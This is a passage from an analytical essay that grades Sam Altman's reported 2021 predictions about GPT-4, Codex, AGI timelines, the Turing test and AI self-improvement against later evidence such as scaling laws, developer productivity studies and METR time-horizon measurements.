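Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain even in a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third as it trains on more text. For GPT-3 the formula gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. Lack of data contributed about four times as much avoidable loss as lack of size, which makes Altman's reported plan look sensible.

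For GPT-4, the writer used 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, which gave a loss of 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 1.87. A straight line fitted to the MMLU scores of earlier models converted this loss to a predicted score of 78.9%.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 200 billion | About 280 billion active, 1.8 trillion in total (leak) |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.63 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI) |
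| Context window | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 and 32,768 tokens |
| MMLU score | 78.9% | 86.4% |
| Input | Text | Text and images |

The compute forecast was almost four times too low. The MMLU forecast was 7.5 percentage points too low, or about 9% of the actual score. The writer expected GPT-4 to get 21.1% of the questions wrong, and it got 13.6% wrong, so the forecast overestimated its mistakes by about 55%. Comparing mistakes is more informative than comparing scores near the top of a test, where few mistakes remain.

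The formula does better with the leaked figures of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens. It gives a loss of 1.83, which the same straight line converts to an MMLU score of about 88%, close to the real one. This suggests that the forecast was too low mainly because the writer underestimated how much computing power OpenAI would use. The remark about size did little harm to the predicted score. One close match is weak evidence for the method, though. DeepMind derived the formula from dense models, and a straight line would eventually predict scores above 100%.

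### Changed plans and the end of giant models

OpenAI had probably not begun GPT-4's main training run when Altman spoke. If the run took 90 to 100 days and ended in August 2022, it started around May, about eight months after the meetup. DeepMind published its Chinchilla results during those months. Some of the wrong claims may therefore have accurately described plans that OpenAI later changed. This is the most natural explanation for the text-only claim, especially if OpenAI added vision after the main run.

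The claim about size can be explained without a change of plan. Google researchers had described a mixture-of-experts model with more than a trillion parameters in January 2021, so Altman could already have had such a design in mind and been referring to active parameters. He could also have been planning a dense model, or p.b. could have left out a qualification while taking notes. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Someone who used the notes to prepare for GPT-4 would have been misled as much by a changed plan as by a bad forecast.

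In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, Altman told an audience at MIT that "we're at the end of the era" of giant models and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. The Decoder reported that he compared the race for more parameters to chipmakers' earlier race for faster clock speeds. He added that parameter counts might still rise but that the focus should be on what models can do. An attendee of the 2021 meetup had recalled him making the clock-speed comparison there, and his MIT remarks lend that recollection some support.

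Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, pointed to cost as a likely motive, since training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million. Altman's remark seems at odds with the leaks suggesting that OpenAI had just built a model ten times the size of GPT-3.

He was right for a while. Erdil estimated from prices and speeds that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had around 200 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, though he thought he could easily be off by a factor of two. Meta's Llama 3.3, whose size is public, had 70 billion and did better than the original GPT-4 across a range of benchmarks. Erdil's main explanation was the sudden demand for chatbots. Once running a model costs more than training it, a company saves money by training a smaller one on more text. Companies had also learned to use a large model's output to teach a small one, which is called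 distillation.

These models are a much better fit than GPT-4 for another of Altman's reported remarks from 2021, that people would be surprised how much more powerful AI could become without more parameters. But Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, and gave about an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4. If the 2026 rumour about GPT-6 Astra is correct, OpenAI has since built a model more than five times GPT-4's size.

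## The claims about coding and AGI against events since

The claims about coding and AGI are harder to grade than those about GPT-4, a single product with one release date, because they depend on how programmers would use AI and on what Altman meant by AGI.

| Reported claim | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available compute goes to Codex before GPT-4 | Probably right | OpenAI's description of GPT-3.5 |
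| Codex will change how programmers work in less than a year | Partly right | Copilot's first year and early trials |
| 50% chance of AGI, or something like it, by about 2035 | Open | Three versions of the claim |
| GPT-5 might be able to pass the Turing test | Right, though an earlier model got there first | A controlled test in 2025 |
| AGI will probably arrive gradually | Open | Faster progress without a sudden jump |
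| Self-improving AI is the sign to watch for | Open, but the sign has begun to appear | AI's growing share of AI research |
| The hardware for AGI probably exists already | Undecidable for now | No AGI to measure against |

### Codex and programming

The "less than a year" predicted for Codex ended in early September 2022. GitHub opened Copilot to everyone on 21 June 2022, for $10 a month. More than 1.2 million people had used the test version over the previous year, when GitHub had over 80 million accounts. GitHub said that in files where programmers had switched it on, Copilot was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python. That figure is a share of the code's text, and typing is only part of a programmer's work.

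The best-known early trial took place in May and June 2022. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited 95 freelance programmers and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. But the confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%, and the task was short, standard and self-contained, which suits a tool that completes code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, put the gains in controlled experiments at 21–56%. They also cite even earlier studies that found little or no measurable effect, even though programmers liked the tools.

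By the deadline, then, Codex had changed how a small minority of programmers typed code. It had not changed how most programmers worked.

The claim that OpenAI would put its computing power into Codex first fits what the company did next. According to OpenAI's documentation for researchers, it trained the GPT-3.5 models on a blend of text and code, and built text-davinci-002, a model for following written instructions, on code-davinci-002, a model for completing code. OpenAI also called GPT-3.5 a "test run" for the training system it later used for GPT-4. So the work on code was a step towards GPT-4, though both needed the same processors. The claim is graded only "probably right" because none of this shows how OpenAI divided its computing power in late 2021.

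The larger change came about four years after the meetup. He and colleagues studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within twelve months. Output meant merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The company approached its target in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

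With more code to check, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and a larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Later fixes and reversals did not increase, so there is no sign that quality collapsed. He and his colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. The company's older code also showed almost no gain. An earlier field study they cite found that experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI.

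Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Autocomplete, the kind of tool that Codex powered in 2021, raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, and app store downloads did not rise to match.

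Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. A standard production formula with that elasticity, and with equal weights chosen for illustration, is:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here Y is output, A is the work that AI speeds up, and H is the work left to people, all starting at 1. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even if A were unlimited, output would rise by no more than 26%, because people would still have to do H. Today's evidence therefore supports Altman's reported claim about how programmers work much better than it would support a claim about how much useful software they produce.

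### Three versions of the AGI date

Altman's AGI forecast survives in three versions. According to the notes, in a line preserved in an attendee's comment, he gave even odds for the first half of the 2030s, a bit later than others at OpenAI expected, with AGI defined as a program able to do most economically useful tasks. The attendee remembered him forecasting something like transformative AI, and explicitly not AI that can do everything humans can, which might take considerably longer. The Decoder reported the forecast as AI taking over numerous human tasks by 2035.

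| Version | What has to happen | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The notes | A program can do most economically useful tasks | A fixed list of paid tasks and a test of AI on each |
| An attendee | AI changes the economy and society on a very large scale | Economic statistics, with a threshold agreed in advance |
| The Decoder | AI takes over numerous tasks from humans | A count of tasks that people have handed over |

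The Decoder's version is so weak that it may already be true. "Numerous" has no fixed number, and the company that He and colleagues studied had handed over much of its code writing and review to AI by April 2026. The version in the notes is far more demanding, but it leaves open whether physical work counts. This matters because a program that could do every office job might still be unable to lay bricks. The attendee's version requires AI to be both capable and in use, and the small rise in software releases suggests that the two can be years apart.

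p.b. didn't think the difference between transformative AI and the definition in the notes was very big. By p.b.'s account, Altman said something about taking the question as it was intended, and used a loose definition along the lines of AI that does a certain number of tasks to a certain standard. p.b. thought the question fitted badly with Altman's expectation of gradual progress. If so, the three versions may differ because the answer was vague, not because anyone misheard it.

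Altman's 50% forecast for AGI by 2035 is also hard to grade on its own. Forecasters often grade a probability with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, but a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Altman's score will therefore be the same whether or not AGI arrives by 2035, though it could still be better or worse than someone else's. A sceptic who gave AGI a 5% chance by 2035 would score about 0.90 if it arrived and almost zero if it didn't.

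Altman's later forecasts are easier to check. In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that AI would mostly run a significant division of OpenAI within "some small single-digit number of years", according to the transcript of *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* on Conversations with Tyler. He also expected an AI to be able to make a chief executive's decisions well before people were comfortable letting it. That autumn he announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

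In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an intern and kept March 2028 as the target for the researcher. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Ten weeks later, the company released less flattering figures. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Both statements can be true because an intern may need help, but OpenAI set the goal, defined "intern" and judged the result itself.

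These goals suggest that Altman now expects faster progress than he did in 2021, when he reportedly gave even odds of AGI by the early 2030s. They don't contradict that estimate, because an AI that does research under supervision is much narrower than a program able to do most economically useful tasks. Building the narrower system could still bring the broader one closer.

### The Turing test

According to the notes, GPT-5 might pass the Turing test. Attendees disagreed over whether Altman was predicting this or explaining why OpenAI would not attempt it. Another model passed the test before GPT-5 came out.

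Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited undergraduates and online participants. Each judge chatted by text for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would pick the AI half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of tests and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%. They picked GPT-4o in 21%, slightly less than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, at 23%.

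The two winning models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% of the time and Llama 38%. GPT-4o had no persona either, so its low score can't be fairly compared with GPT-4.5's 73%. The judges also had only five minutes, and an expert with an hour might well have done better.

Jones and Bergen released their results on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Altman was right that a model of about GPT-5's generation could pass the Turing test. Attendees remembered him expecting it to take a lot of effort, perhaps a few years, which seems to have been an overestimate. OpenAI never had to make that effort, because it built a general model and two outside researchers wrote the prompt. Altman told Cowen that GPT-3 had already given him a glimmer of "the spiritual Turing test getting passed",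 which is a much looser standard.

### The warning sign

Attendees recalled that Altman would move towards expecting a fast takeoff (a sudden, rapid rise in AI capability) if AI began improving itself or if the slope of a graph of AI abilities changed markedly. Nobody learned what the graph's vertical axis measured.

The best-known candidate for such a graph comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave AI models the same tasks. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), it was doubling about every 3.6 months by November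 2026.

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year (2^(12/7)), and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold (2^(12/3.6)). On a logarithmic graph, the line has become almost twice as steep. The best public models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours twenty months later. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours.

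The change was gradual. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, with no very large jumps. The figure also depends on METR's choice of tasks. METR (2026) reported that when it revised its test suite in January 2026, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which is within the older estimate's range of 129 to 211 days. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their compute on reinforcement learning. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

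The missing vertical axis turned out to be a serious problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argued that AI capability has no scale on which each unit represents the same improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, nobody can say whether capability itself is speeding up or only a particular measure of it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes earlier progress look too fast, but it cannot explain the recent acceleration, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

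*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is the relevant figure for Altman's question about the slope.

METR's horizons are also a poor guide to messy work inside a company. OpenAI's agents completed a little under half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, so their 50% horizon on that work was roughly two to four hours or slightly less, around a tenth of METR's highest figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found larger gaps for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolations from METR's data were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The gaps probably exist because companies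 can most easily train models on work whose results a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### AI that speeds up AI research

METR examined AI self-improvement directly at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment drew on private company data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues note in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributed perhaps 80% of the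 current acceleration to AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress implies a far larger effect on researchers. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double total progress. If algorithms contribute two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 by now, since the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

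The estimate depends heavily on that simple model, and staff are poor judges of their own speed. But even the low end of METR's range would mean that AI is measurably helping to build its successors. In response, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. All of them now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down.

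Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts the case for earlier full automation of AI research but is less sure that an explosion would follow. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips, each improvement in AI has to produce enough extra research to make the next one come faster. A shortage of compute for experiments could still prevent this. Attendees remembered Altman making a similar point in 2021, that self-improvement would be a reason to take a fast takeoff much more seriously but would not prove that one had begun.

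### Hardware and algorithms

Altman reportedly thought that, with enough investment, the hardware for AGI probably existed already, and that larger models and breakthroughs in algorithms were still missing. Nobody can check the hardware claim until someone builds AGI and measures what it needs. Even then the answer may be unclear, because newer chips mostly do the same calculations faster and more cheaply, and a company could in principle use a larger number of 2021 chips instead. The answer would then depend on how much money counts as "enough investment", which the reported claim doesn't specify.

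The part about algorithms has held up better. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, attributes much of the recent acceleration to models that spend more computation on a question before answering, chiefly by writing out long chains of reasoning, which they learn to do through reinforcement learning. One attendee remembered Altman talking about models that would think for longer about harder questions. But this breakthrough increased the demand for hardware, since every hard question now takes more computation to answer. By October 2025 Altman was discussing energy as the main limit on making more chips.

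Davidson takes the doubling at Anthropic as evidence against the strongest claims that compute holds research back, because AI labour produced most of the doubling. He also raises the possibility that some algorithms may only work, or only be discoverable, at a scale of training that nobody has yet reached. Researchers would then need more hardware to find the missing algorithms, which would undermine the distinction in Altman's claim.
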